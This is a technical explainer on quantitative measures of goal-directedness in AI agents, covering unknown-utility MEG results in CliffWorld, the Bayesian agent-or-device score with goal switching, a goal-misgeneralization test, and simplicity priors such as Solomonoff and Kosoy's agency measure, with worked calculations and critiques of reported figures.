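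The extra freedom raises the score of the mouse that always gets the cheese on the left but only 60% of the time on the right. That mouse scored 0.19 when the utility depended only on getting the cheese. If the states record both where the cheese is and where the mouse ends up, and each state has its own reward, the predicted policy has to match the success rate on each side separately. The average entropy of the prediction is then half of 0 plus half of 0.673, or 0.337 nats, and the score rises to 0.693 − 0.337, or about 0.36.

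In this example, the best-fitting reward for cheese on the right is 0.41 higher than the reward for no cheese. The reward for cheese on the left has to grow without limit, because the mouse always gets the cheese when it is on the left. Ziebart and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the predicted policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The only effect on the score is that the search approaches the correct value without reaching it, as in the known-utility case.

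Many weights can achieve the best fit. For instance, adding 5 to the reward of every state doesn't change the fit, because every run has the same length and so gains the same total reward. This ambiguity is a serious problem for IRL, which aims to recover the reward. Gleave and Toyer note that rewards which explain the demonstrations equally well can still disagree about states that the demonstrator never visited. The ambiguity doesn't affect a goal-directedness score, since all the best-fitting weights give the same value.

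Ziebart and colleagues say that the underlying problem is convex, while Gleave and Toyer say that in general it is not. This apparent disagreement comes from the choice of variables. The chance of reaching a state two steps ahead is a product of action probabilities, so matching visitation counts is not a linear constraint on those probabilities. If the unknowns are instead the visitation counts of state-action pairs, the constraints are linear and the entropy is concave. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses this second choice for a problem with very many interacting agents and again gets a convex problem for the weights. The disagreement doesn't matter for computing MEG, because the search runs over the weights.

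Estimating the score from recorded runs biases it upward, as it does when the utility function is known, and the bias grows with the number of parameters. For an agent that acts at random, n runs inflate the score by about 1/(2n) nats per free parameter. A utility function with a separate reward for each of CliffWorld's 40 squares has up to 39 free parameters, because adding the same constant to every reward has no effect. With a hundred runs, the bias could therefore raise a true score of 0 to about 0.2 nats. Ziebart and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights to handle sampling error.

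### A neural network can get stuck

MacDermott and colleagues wrote Algorithm 2 for any family in which the utility changes smoothly with θ, including neural networks. Predictive accuracy is still concave in the rewards, but the rewards are now a nonlinear function of θ, so the accuracy may have several peaks in θ.

A family with one curved parameter is enough to show this. Suppose a mouse chooses one of ten squares in a single move. It picks the leftmost square half the time, the rightmost 30% of the time, and each of the eight squares between them 2.5% of the time. The family says that the mouse wants to be on one particular square, and θ is the position of that square. With the best β for each position, the scores are:

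| Position of the goal | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Leftmost square | 0.51 |
| Any square in between | 0.04 |
| Rightmost square | 0.15 |

A search that starts with the goal on the right and moves it one square at a time stays there and returns 0.15, although the family contains a goal that scores 0.51. If the reward for each square can be set independently, the search reaches 0.86 from any starting point.

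As in the search over β alone, the algorithm can return a score that is too low but not one that is too high. MacDermott and colleagues therefore call the result a lower bound on the true score, which is only approximate if the algorithm estimates soft values and returns by sampling instead of calculating them exactly. A high score shows that some goal in the family predicts the behaviour well, but a low score may mean either that no goal does or that the search missed it.

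Some theory suggests that false peaks matter less for very wide networks. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study a reward network with one hidden layer of m units and train only the weights that lead into that layer. They show that, for a fixed policy, the objective is concave in those weights up to an error of order 1/√m. As m grows, the network behaves more like a linear function of its weights, for which the earlier guarantee holds. They leave finite widths to future work. For 256 units, 1/√m is 1/16, but we can't tell how large the error is without the constant that multiplies it.

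Gleave and Toyer mention another drawback of non-linear rewards in IRL: the resulting policy is no longer the most random one that matches a fixed list of feature counts. MEG does not have this problem because it fixes only the expected return, whether or not the utility is linear.

### Results in CliffWorld with an unknown utility

MacDermott and colleagues computed unknown-utility MEG for the same CliffWorld policies as before. They represented the family of utility functions with a neural network that takes a state and returns its utility, using one hidden layer of 256 units. Because the result depends on the network's random starting weights, they report the mean of several runs. They ran all the experiments on an ordinary laptop with a four-core processor.

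For the optimal policies, the scores in nats were:

| Length of the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The unknown-utility score stays high as the goal region grows. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* attributes this to an optimal policy heading for the nearest goal squares and ignoring the rest. A plot of where the policy goes when the region has four squares supports this. A utility function that rewards only the nearer squares therefore fits the behaviour better than the true reward does, because fewer policies do well on it.

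This is sensible for a measure of prediction, but the best-fitting goal may differ from the one the designers used. Someone who read the fitted utility as the agent's real goal would conclude that the agent doesn't care about the further squares, when in fact it has no reason to go there.

For policies that take a random action with probability ε, the unknown-utility scores were:

| ε | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
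|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

At ε = 0.1, the known-utility score was only 2.4. Random moves onto the cliff may greatly reduce the return, but if the agent still spends most of its time on the same squares, a utility function fitted to those visits can predict most of its moves.

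The scores at the bottom of the table look wrong. Close to uniform play, the score should grow roughly with the square of the departure from it. The mouse that chooses between left and right, for example, scores 0.005 at ε = 0.9 and 0.046 at ε = 0.7, about nine times as much for three times the departure. The same scaling, applied to the CliffWorld score of 1.0 at ε = 0.6, gives about 0.56 at ε = 0.7, 0.25 at 0.8 and 0.06 at 0.9, but the reported scores are all close to 0.1. The most likely explanation is that the search stopped too early at 0.7 and 0.8. If so, the tiny spread between runs doesn't show that the scores are right, because all the runs could have stopped at about the same place.

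### The missing 3.5 nats

The first row of the goal-region table shows a clearer sign of trouble. The true reward depends only on the square, and 256 hidden units are more than enough to give each of 40 squares its own value. The family therefore contains the true reward, or comes as close to it as we like, so the unknown-utility score should be at least 37.8, but the reported mean is 34.3.

The search could have got stuck at a local maximum, or it could have stopped too early, since the policy is optimal and the best fit requires rewards that grow without limit. The spread of 2.6 is much larger than in the other rows, which suggests that the runs ended at different points.

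Part of the shortfall may come from taking the mean. If every run gives a lower bound, the best estimate is the highest result, and averaging it with worse ones lowers the estimate. With a mean of 34.3 and a spread of 2.6, one of the runs may well have reached 37.8. Restarts take little compute here. If the horizon is 40 steps, a backward pass through CliffWorld takes at most 40 × 4 × 2 × 40 = 12,800 multiplications, so a laptop can do thousands of rounds quickly.

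A more decisive check is to replace the network with a table of 40 rewards and fix β at 1. The fit is then concave, and a round takes the same two passes as before. The table includes every utility function over squares that the network can express, so the network can't score higher than the table's peak. We can tell how close the search is to that peak by comparing the visitation counts of the soft-optimal policy with those of π, and if they still differ, the search needs to continue. For an MDP this small, there is little reason to use a network except to test a method meant for larger problems.

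When we know the true reward, we can also train the network to reproduce it, set β to the value that Algorithm 1 found, and run Algorithm 2 from there. The score starts close to 37.8, and small enough steps can only raise it. If this run ends higher than the runs with random starting weights, those runs did not reach the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues do not report this check or comment on the gap.

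### Which variables the utility may depend on

A family of utility functions also needs a list of variables for the utility to depend on, and the score can change completely with that list. Take a mouse that always goes to the cheese and another that always goes left, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side:

| Utility may depend on | Always goes to the cheese | Always goes left |
|---|---|---|
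| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| The square where the mouse ends up | 0 | 0.69 |
| That square and the position of the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A perfectly consistent mouse scores 0 if the utility function uses the wrong variable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise reading MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score does not show that the agent has no goal. They also allow variables that the agent cannot influence. For example, an agent that follows instructions looks fully goal-directed only if the utility can depend on the instruction, just as the utility for the cheese-seeking mouse in the second row must be able to depend on the position of the cheese.

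If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, then for any deterministic policy, some utility function rewards exactly what the policy does in each state. Every deterministic policy therefore gets the maximum score of T · log |A|, even one whose action in each state was picked once at random. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would tell us little.

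The proposed remedy is to leave actions out of the utility, but this works only if the remaining variables do not reveal the actions. In the last row of the table, the final square reveals which way the mouse went, and the cheese's position is what the mouse saw beforehand, so every deterministic mouse gets the maximum score. Rewards on single squares of a larger grid reveal less. For example, after a whole number of circuits, an agent that walks clockwise around a block has made the same visits as one that walks anticlockwise. Any utility over squares gives both agents the same value, so neither gets the maximum score.

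The choice of variables also affects the amount of computation. CliffWorld has 40 rewards to fit if they depend only on the square and 160 if they depend on the square and the action. Neither choice makes soft value iteration noticeably slower, because it already goes through every action in every state. Using variables that the state does not yet record requires much more computation. For example, recording whether the agent has visited each of five squares turns 40 states into 1,280, as adding five doors would.

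A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* sometimes lets us avoid such additions. If the agent can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the distant outcome. This is because we can replace the utility of the distant outcome with its average given the nearer variables without changing any policy's expected return, so the soft-optimal policies stay the same. For example, if tomorrow's variables capture everything through which an agent affects next week, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's events must also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's. The MDP can therefore end tomorrow, although we can no longer tell from the score which of the two the agent cares about.

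## Comparing goals with fixed reactions: the Bayesian agent-or-device score

MEG compares a goal's predictions with those of uniform random choice, a baseline that is easy to beat. A toy car that turns left at every wall is much more predictable than one that moves at random, so a reward function fitted to its route may score well, even though "turn left at walls" is the better explanation. Orseau and colleagues instead compare goals with fixed reactions of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as the earlier work closest to their own.

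### Two explanations and Bayes' rule

The test environment is a gridworld with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed positions. At each step the system moves one square up, down, left or right. The experimenters choose the moves, so the runs illustrate kinds of behaviour and do not come from trained systems.

Each run has two likelihoods. G is the probability of the run's moves if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals and error rates. D is the probability of the same moves if the system is a device, averaged over possible reactions. Orseau and colleagues treat agent and device as equally probable before seeing the run. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability, meaning the probability once we take the run into account:

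P(agent | run) = G / (G + D)

The same paper proposes Solomonoff and speed priors over all computable devices, but its experiments use the much smaller families below.

### The likelihood under the goals

With probability 1 − ε, the model agent picks uniformly at random among the best actions for its goal. With probability ε, it picks uniformly among the other actions. This differs slightly from the usual ε-greedy policy, in which the random choice can also be a best action. Unlike the soft-optimal policy in MEG, the model agent's policy gives a small detour the same probability as a disastrous mistake.

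Nobody knows the agent's ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If k of the T moves were best actions, the average has a closed form:

∫ (1 − ε)ᵏ εᵀ⁻ᵏ dε = 1 / [ (T + 1) · C(T, k) ]

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The calculation of G goes as follows:

1. For each goal, solve the MDP with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 elsewhere, and list the best actions on every square.
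2. Go through the run and count the moves that were best actions for that goal.
3. For each of these moves, divide by the number of best actions on that square. For each other move, divide by the number of remaining actions.
4. Multiply the result by the closed form above.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every goal and take the average.

The closed form is equivalent to learning the error rate during the run. After t moves, of which k were best, the probability that the next move is a best one is (k + 1)/(t + 2). This probability starts at 1/2 and rises as long as the agent makes no mistakes.

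A program needs a special case for squares where all four moves are equally good. No other move is left to receive the probability ε on these squares, so without the special case the four probabilities would add up to only 1 − ε.

### 4²⁴ devices without a list

A device reacts to its last move, which is one of four, and to the square ahead, which can be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 contexts. A deterministic device is a table that assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. Scoring them all at a million tables per second would take nearly nine years.

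Orseau and colleagues avoid the list by giving the device an unknown probability for each move in each context, and averaging over all such probabilities with equal weight. A device that strictly follows one table is an extreme case of this. The probabilities in one context are independent of those in another, so the average over whole devices is a product of separate averages, one per context. If the device met a context n times and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, the factor for that context is:

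3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!

D is the product of these factors. A context that never occurs has a factor of 1, so the program only needs to count moves in the contexts that do occur. The formula is equivalent to updating the move probabilities during the run, where a move that the device has made m times in n visits to a context has probability (m + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit.

### Ten moves along a corridor

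Suppose the system starts facing right and moves right ten times along an empty corridor. At each step, right is the only best move for the red balloon and a wrong move for the other three.

The red goal gives the run a likelihood of 1/11, because T and k are both 10. Each of the other goals gives (1/3)¹⁰ × 1/11, or less than two millionths, which we can ignore. Averaging over four goals makes G about 1/44, or 0.023. The device is in the same context throughout, so D = 3! · 10!/13! = 6/1716, or 0.0035. The posterior probability of an agent is therefore 0.023/(0.023 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

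The agent explanation scores higher because, given the red goal, it only requires inferring whether the system makes mistakes, while the device formula requires inferring which of four moves the system prefers.

A bend in the corridor strengthens the evidence for a goal. If the system moves right five times, meets a wall and then moves up five times, G is still about 1/44, since the goal also predicts the turn. The device now has three contexts, with factors of 1/56, 1/4 and 1/35, so D falls to 1/7,840 and the posterior rises to 0.994. But if the system keeps making the same turn, the device formula gives that turn an increasing probability.

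These figures depend on the even prior. If the prior probability that a system is an agent were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the probability for the straight corridor would be 0.06 instead of 0.87.

### Results on the grid

Orseau and colleagues report negative log-likelihoods in nats, so the lower figure marks the better explanation:

| Run | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
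| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 suffice | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The verdicts match what most people would say. Circling and wall-following look like reactions, and both trips to a balloon look like the pursuit of a goal. (For the wall-following run, the paper prints 17.24 as the negative log of the agent's posterior. The likelihoods imply 25.46, which doesn't change the verdict.)

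The roundabout trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct trip to the magenta one (11.5 nats versus 6.9). Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. A longer run also lets more evidence accumulate. The posterior measures how sure we can be that the system has a goal, not how well it pursues it.

For the random run, the device gets a posterior of 0.92, but both explanations predict the moves worse than uniform guessing would. The paper lists the moves in each context, and putting these counts into the device formula gives 141.64 nats, the reported figure. The counts add up to 99 moves, so uniform guessing would give 99 × ln 4, or 137.2 nats (lower is better). If we added "moves at random" as a third explanation with equal prior weight, it would get a posterior of about 0.99. The score only compares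 the explanations it includes, so a high posterior for one may just mean that the other is worse.

### When the system changes its goal

In another run, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. (The paper calls the first balloon magenta, but its account of how the goal probabilities change fits blue better.) No single goal explains both halves of the route. The device model fits better, with a negative log-likelihood of 64.5 against 92.1 for the agent model, so the system looks like a device.

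Orseau and colleagues point out that people often switch goals midway, so they also tried an agent that can switch. At step t, it keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one from all four, so switches become rarer as the run goes on.

Adding up every possible sequence of goals would take 4ᵀ terms, more than 10¹⁸ for a run of 30 steps. A method from data compression, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, describe, avoids this by keeping a single weight for each goal:

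1. Start with a weight of 1/4 for each goal.
2. Predict the next move by averaging the predictions of the four goals, using the weights.
3. Multiply each goal's weight by the probability it gave to the actual move, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Multiply every weight by t/(t + 1), and add 1/4 × 1/(t + 1) to each.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to the end of the run. The product of the probabilities given to the actual moves is the likelihood.

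One weight per goal is enough because the chance of a switch does not depend on which goals the agent had earlier. Two sequences that end in the same goal have the same probabilities for what comes next, so we can add their weights.

With switching, the agent's figure drops from 92.1 to 30.3, well below the device's 64.5. Veness and colleagues prove that allowing switches adds at most (m + 1)(ln M + ln n) nats to the figure for the best sequence of models, where that sequence has m switches among M models in n steps. For one switch among four goals in 50 steps, the bound is 10.6 nats, much less than the 61.8 nats by which switching improved the fit here.

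The closed form for ε no longer works, because whether a move counts as a best action depends on which goal the agent had at that step. Orseau and colleagues instead run the switching calculation for 50 equally spaced values of ε from 0 to 1 and average the results. They warn that this may become inaccurate after a few hundred steps.

Comparing the grid of 50 values with the exact integral for a single goal shows why. For one mistake in 50 steps, the negative log of the average is 7.95 on the grid and 7.84 exactly. For one mistake in 500 steps, the figures are 18.1 and 12.4. The best ε in the 500-step case is 0.002, but the nearest grid values are 0, at which mistakes are impossible, and 0.02, at which we would expect ten.

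Scoring a run takes one update per goal at each step. With switching, these updates are repeated for each of the 50 values of ε. A run of 66 steps with four goals therefore takes 264 updates without switching and 13,200 with it, and a computer does either in no noticeable time.

### Which goals to allow

Orseau and colleagues consider describing the wall-following system as wanting to avoid walls, but reply that its behaviour no longer seems agent-like once we see the simple rule behind it. Their calculation doesn't test this description, because all four goals it includes are balloons. The "device" result therefore depends partly on which goals were included.

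Allowing every goal would be worse. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for any deterministic behaviour there is a goal, together with an environment the system could believe it is in, for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In one such environment, success becomes impossible as soon as the system does anything else. The paper names the theorem as a challenge for the approach in *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor also worked on.

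In the gridworld the environment is known, but a reward for following a particular table of reactions has the same effect. Suppose we allow 4²⁴ equally weighted goals, one for each table, and each goal gives a reward of 1 for every move that agrees with its table. Suppose also that a system circles a two-by-two block of empty squares for 24 steps, meeting each of four contexts six times.

The device formula gives 1/84 for each context, so D is 1/84⁴, or about one in 50 million. One in 256 (4⁴) of the tables agrees with every move, and each goal based on such a table gives the run a likelihood of 1/25, so G is about 1/6,400. The circling system, the paper's clearest example of a device, now has a posterior probability of 0.9999 of being an agent.

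Goals and devices describe the same tables here. The goals score higher because the agent has one error rate for the whole run, while the device formula estimates the probabilities separately in each context. Equal weights do not prevent goals that merely restate the behaviour from scoring higher.

### A goal for every square

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the score with a longer list of goals. They studied trained systems that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, they trained neural networks to play the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the networks generally ignored it and ran to the end.

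Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment combined with G greater than D, on average over the system's runs there. They include the second condition because a system that has lost its skills also earns low reward.

They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted runs, not with the trained networks. The goals were to reach each accessible square, plus the intended goal, all with equal weight and no switching. They averaged over ε as before. The device reacted to the type of square ahead: empty, wall, start or goal. The negative log-likelihoods were:

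| Scripted behaviour | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and moves randomly elsewhere | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |

The score distinguishes the two kinds of failure: it favours the agent model for the system that goes to the old position and the device model for the system that is lost. But the gap between the models is only about three nats for the lost system, and uniform guessing over its 50 random steps would give 69.3 nats, about the same as the device model. As in the earlier random run, the score labels the system a "device" even though neither model explains its behaviour.

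The test was also easy, because all the competent runs follow a shortest path to one square, exactly what the agent model predicts for the goal of reaching that square. The figures are comparable only within a row. The script prescribes the same path for the first two rows, but their device figures differ by more than 9 nats, so the scored runs were probably different.

Each extra goal takes weight from the rest, because the Bayesian score averages over all the candidates instead of keeping only the best one, as MEG does. In the straight corridor, if only one goal fits, replacing four goals with 401 reduces G from 1/44 to 1/4,411 and the posterior probability of the agent explanation from 0.87 to 0.06. Usually several goals fit, since moving right is also the best way to reach squares further along the corridor. At least 16 of the 401 must fit for the agent explanation to be more probable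 than the device explanation.

The longer list also requires more planning. Langosco and colleagues give no running time, so the figures here are estimates. If moves always succeed, one round of value iteration on 400 squares takes 400 × 4 = 1,600 updates. The furthest squares on an open grid are 38 moves apart, so one goal needs about 38 rounds, or 61,000 updates. Planning for 400 goals therefore takes about 24 million updates, a hundred times as many as for four goals. A maze can need more rounds because its routes are longer. Scoring a 50-step run afterwards takes about 200 updates for four goals and 20,000 for 400 goals.

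That is still quick on a laptop. But a grid ten times as wide has a hundred times as many squares, a hundred times as many goals and about ten times as many rounds, so planning takes about 100,000 times as long. Langosco and colleagues say that the computation "quickly becomes intractable" in large and complex environments, and that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small gridworlds.

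## Simplicity priors that cannot be computed, and their substitutes

If all goals have equal weight, a goal that merely restates the behaviour can win, as the 4²⁴ goals based on reaction tables did for the circling system. Several definitions therefore give a utility function less weight the longer its shortest description is. "Reach the top right corner" takes only a few words, while a goal that restates an arbitrary routine is as long as the routine. No program can compute these weights, so calculating a score requires a substitute.

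### Shortest programs

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because hardly any such records can be printed by a much shorter program.

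Switching to a different universal machine changes the Kolmogorov complexity K by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. This constant hardly matters for long objects, but for a goal like "reach square 57", the interpreter may be longer than the program that describes the goal.

The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another. Orseau and colleagues say that this would be the best choice for the device side of their score if computation were free:

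D = Σ over devices d of 2^(−ℓ(d)) · d(run)

Here d ranges over all programs that predict the system's next move from its past, and d(run) is the probability that d assigns to the recorded moves. The mixture D is at least as large as any single term in the sum, so if a 100-bit program describes the system correctly, the log-probability of the run under D is at most 100 bits (69 nats) lower than under that program, however long the run is.

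### Why no program can compute them

Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K. We could build it into a program of perhaps 11,000 bits that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists because there are too few short programs to print every string. But no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the program that computes K cannot exist.

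A similar argument works for the Solomonoff prior. Suppose we could compute D for a system that moves left or right. We could then write a device that computes the probability of each move, given the past, and makes the less likely one. After n steps, D is at most 2^(−n), because each move had a probability of at most 1/2. But the device has a program of fixed length ℓ, so D is always at least 2^(−ℓ). These bounds contradict each other once n exceeds ℓ, so D cannot be computed.

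We can approximate D from below. In round k, we execute the first k programs for k steps each, and add a program's contribution to the total as soon as it has finished predicting the run. The total never falls, and it gets as close to D as we like. But we never know how close it is, because a program still running after a billion steps may finish on the next step or never. For K, the same search keeps the shortest program found so far, whose length is an upper bound on K.

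One-sided estimates are still useful alone, but a ratio of two of them can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that after a day the search has found contributions of 0.010 to the goal side G and 0.001 to the device side D. The probability of an agent, G/(G + D), is 0.91. On the second day, a slow five-bit device program finishes and predicts the run perfectly. It adds 1/32 to D, and the probability drops to 0.24. A slow goal program could raise it again on the third day. The total weight of the unfinished programs limits how much the probability can still change, but this limit does not shrink to zero because the total always includes programs that never finish.

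A difference of two complexities has the same problem. If the search has found a 300-bit program for a policy and a 100-bit program for a goal, the estimated gap is 200 bits, but the true complexities might be 120 and 90 bits, a gap of 30 bits.

### Universal IRL

Orseau and colleagues use the name "universal IRL" for the version of their score that also puts a Solomonoff prior on goals:

G = Σ over reward functions u of 2^(−ℓ(u)) · π_u(run)

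Here u ranges over all computable reward functions, ℓ(u) is the length of the program for u, and π_u(run) is the probability that an agent pursuing u makes the recorded moves, averaged over the agent's error rate as before. A reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the whole history so far, so it can depend on anything that has happened. They describe the calculation as inverting AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which plans and learns with a Solomonoff prior over environments.

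Even one term of this sum can take a lot of computation. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the planner cannot treat two routes to the same square as equivalent. With four actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ histories, or about a trillion.

The Solomonoff prior over devices also has a problem that faster computers would not solve. As Orseau and colleagues point out, it already includes programs that plan. A device can consist of a general planner of c bits followed by the description of a goal, so D is at least about 2^(−c) · G. With a 10-bit planner, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed 1,024 to 1, even after a million purposeful moves.

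A similar limit applies in the other direction, because a reward for doing exactly what a deterministic device would do has a description only slightly longer than the device's. The agent explanation is then penalized only for this small difference in length and by the factor of T + 1 for its unknown error rate. If neither explanation is restricted, each can therefore mimic the other, and the result depends largely on constants that vary with the choice of machine.

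### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, compares the complexity of a goal with how hard it is to do well at that goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she defines the agency of a policy π as:

g(π) = sup over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The supremum (in effect, the maximum) is over computable utility functions U, which assign a number from 0 to 1 to each infinite history, and over universal machines M. Each M defines a Solomonoff prior over environments, which represents the agent's beliefs. The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility under that prior is at least as high as π's. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M. A policy π scores highly if, for some simple goal and simple beliefs, only complicated policies do as well as π.

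A variant replaces the complexity of the simplest rival with the rarity of all rivals:

g′(π) = sup over U, M of [ log 1/Pr(π′ does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ]

Here π′ is a random policy from a Solomonoff prior over policies, and the logarithm has base 2. A policy of complexity k has probability at least about 2^(−k) under this prior, so g′ can't exceed g by more than a constant. It is an open problem whether g and g′ always agree up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers g because she can show that it takes arbitrarily high values that nearly equal the complexity of the policy itself, and she doesn't know whether g′ does too.

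The tailored goal that rewards exactly what π does fails the test. Its complexity is about K(π), and π is one of the policies that do at least as well, so the difference is at most about zero. For the same reason, no computable policy can score much more than K(π). The length of any program for π is at least K(π), so it gives an easy upper bound on the score. A policy that runs on a machine with n internal states scores at most on the order of n log n.

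In a finite MDP with known probabilities, however, the measure fails. Value iteration is a short program, so for any utility function U there is an optimal policy whose program consists of U, the MDP and a constant number of extra bits. If the MDP is given, the complexity of the simplest rival and the score of every policy therefore exceed K(U) by at most that constant. Kosoy noticed this problem when she first proposed the measure. Her full definition avoids it only because the agent's beliefs are a Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable, so no program can plan exactly with it.

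*PreDCA*, another author's account of Kosoy's alignment proposal, weights each goal U in proportion to 2^(−K(U)), where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U, divided by the probability that a random policy does at least as well by that goal as the person does. To get an informative number from an MDP, we could draw the random policies uniformly, but a reader objects that the formula would then favour a goal that copies the person's behaviour exactly. According to a reply, this happens whenever there are more than two actions, because each additional action specified in the goal adds one symbol to its program but divides the probability by the number of actions.

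The count in the reply is wrong, because naming one of four actions takes two bits, which exactly cancels the factor of four. The objection does hold for behaviour with a short description. Suppose a 20-bit program describes how to circle a block for 24 steps. A random sequence of moves matches this with probability 4^(−24), or 2^(−48), so the goal "circle like this" scores 48 − 20 = 28 bits. With a simplicity prior over policies, circling is itself likely, and the score disappears.

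Another reader asks how a physical computer could use a formula that contains K. The reply is that the AI would make increasingly informed guesses with something like logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. These guesses have no error bound either.

### A corner goal against a reward table

A system on an open 10-by-10 grid, where every move succeeds, illustrates the effect of description lengths. It goes from the bottom left corner to the top right corner in 18 moves, alternating between right and up.

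The first explanation is "reach the top right corner". Naming one of 100 squares takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Right and up are equally good on each of the first 17 moves, so this explanation gives each direction a probability of 1/2, and only the last move is certain. Its total log loss on the route is therefore 17 bits.

The rival is a full table of rewards in which each square on the route is worth more than the one before and all other squares are worth nothing. The system cannot reach the k-th square of the route before step k, so following the route is the only optimal plan, and the table predicts every move. With 5 bits per square, enough for 32 reward levels, the table takes 500 bits. (Both explanations have to learn the error rate, which costs them the same, so we can leave it out.)

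| Explanation | Description | Lost on one run | Total, one run | Total, 30 identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | 6.6 | 17 | 23.6 | 516.6 |
| Full reward table | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

After one run, the table fits better than the corner goal by 17 bits, a factor of 131,072. When description lengths are included, the corner goal scores better by 476 bits. If the system takes exactly the same route every time, the table overtakes the corner goal on the 30th run.

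That number depends heavily on the code. A code for routes could name the corner in 6.6 bits and list the 17 choices in another 17, or 23.6 bits in total. Ignoring the few bits needed to identify the code, this explanation would tie with the corner goal after one run and lead by 17 bits after two. A code with a phrase for "alternate" would make the description even shorter. Kolmogorov complexity removes this dependence, up to a constant, by taking the shortest description in any code, which makes it uncomputable.

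### Short lists and sparse rewards

The simplest substitute is a finite list of goals with equal weights, such as the four balloons in *Agents and Devices*, which lets us compute G exactly. On the 10-by-10 grid, encoding "reach square x" in log₂ 100 bits gives each goal a weight of 1/100, the same as listing the 100 squares with equal weights. Using such a list means treating every goal on it as simple and every other goal as impossible, so the judgement of whoever wrote the list replaces a measurement of simplicity.

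Sparsity is less restrictive because it allows any reward function. It counts the transitions with a nonzero reward, and researchers who train classifiers on sampled rewards use it this way. The 10-by-10 grid has 400 pairs of square and move. Identifying the one pair with a nonzero reward takes 8.6 bits, and identifying five takes 36.3, plus the bits for the size of each reward. A program can compute this code length immediately.

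However, sparsity does not capture any other kind of pattern. The goal "stay on the black squares of the chessboard" is simple to say, but it rewards 50 of the 100 squares, and specifying which 50 takes 96 bits. Under this measure, it is about as complex as a random selection of 50 squares.

### Charging for time

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior keeps the general programs but gives less weight to slow ones. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a version that divides each program's weight by its running time, so running for a million steps lowers a program's weight as much as adding about 20 bits to its length. Because slow programs have little weight, we can stop the search with a known bound on the error.

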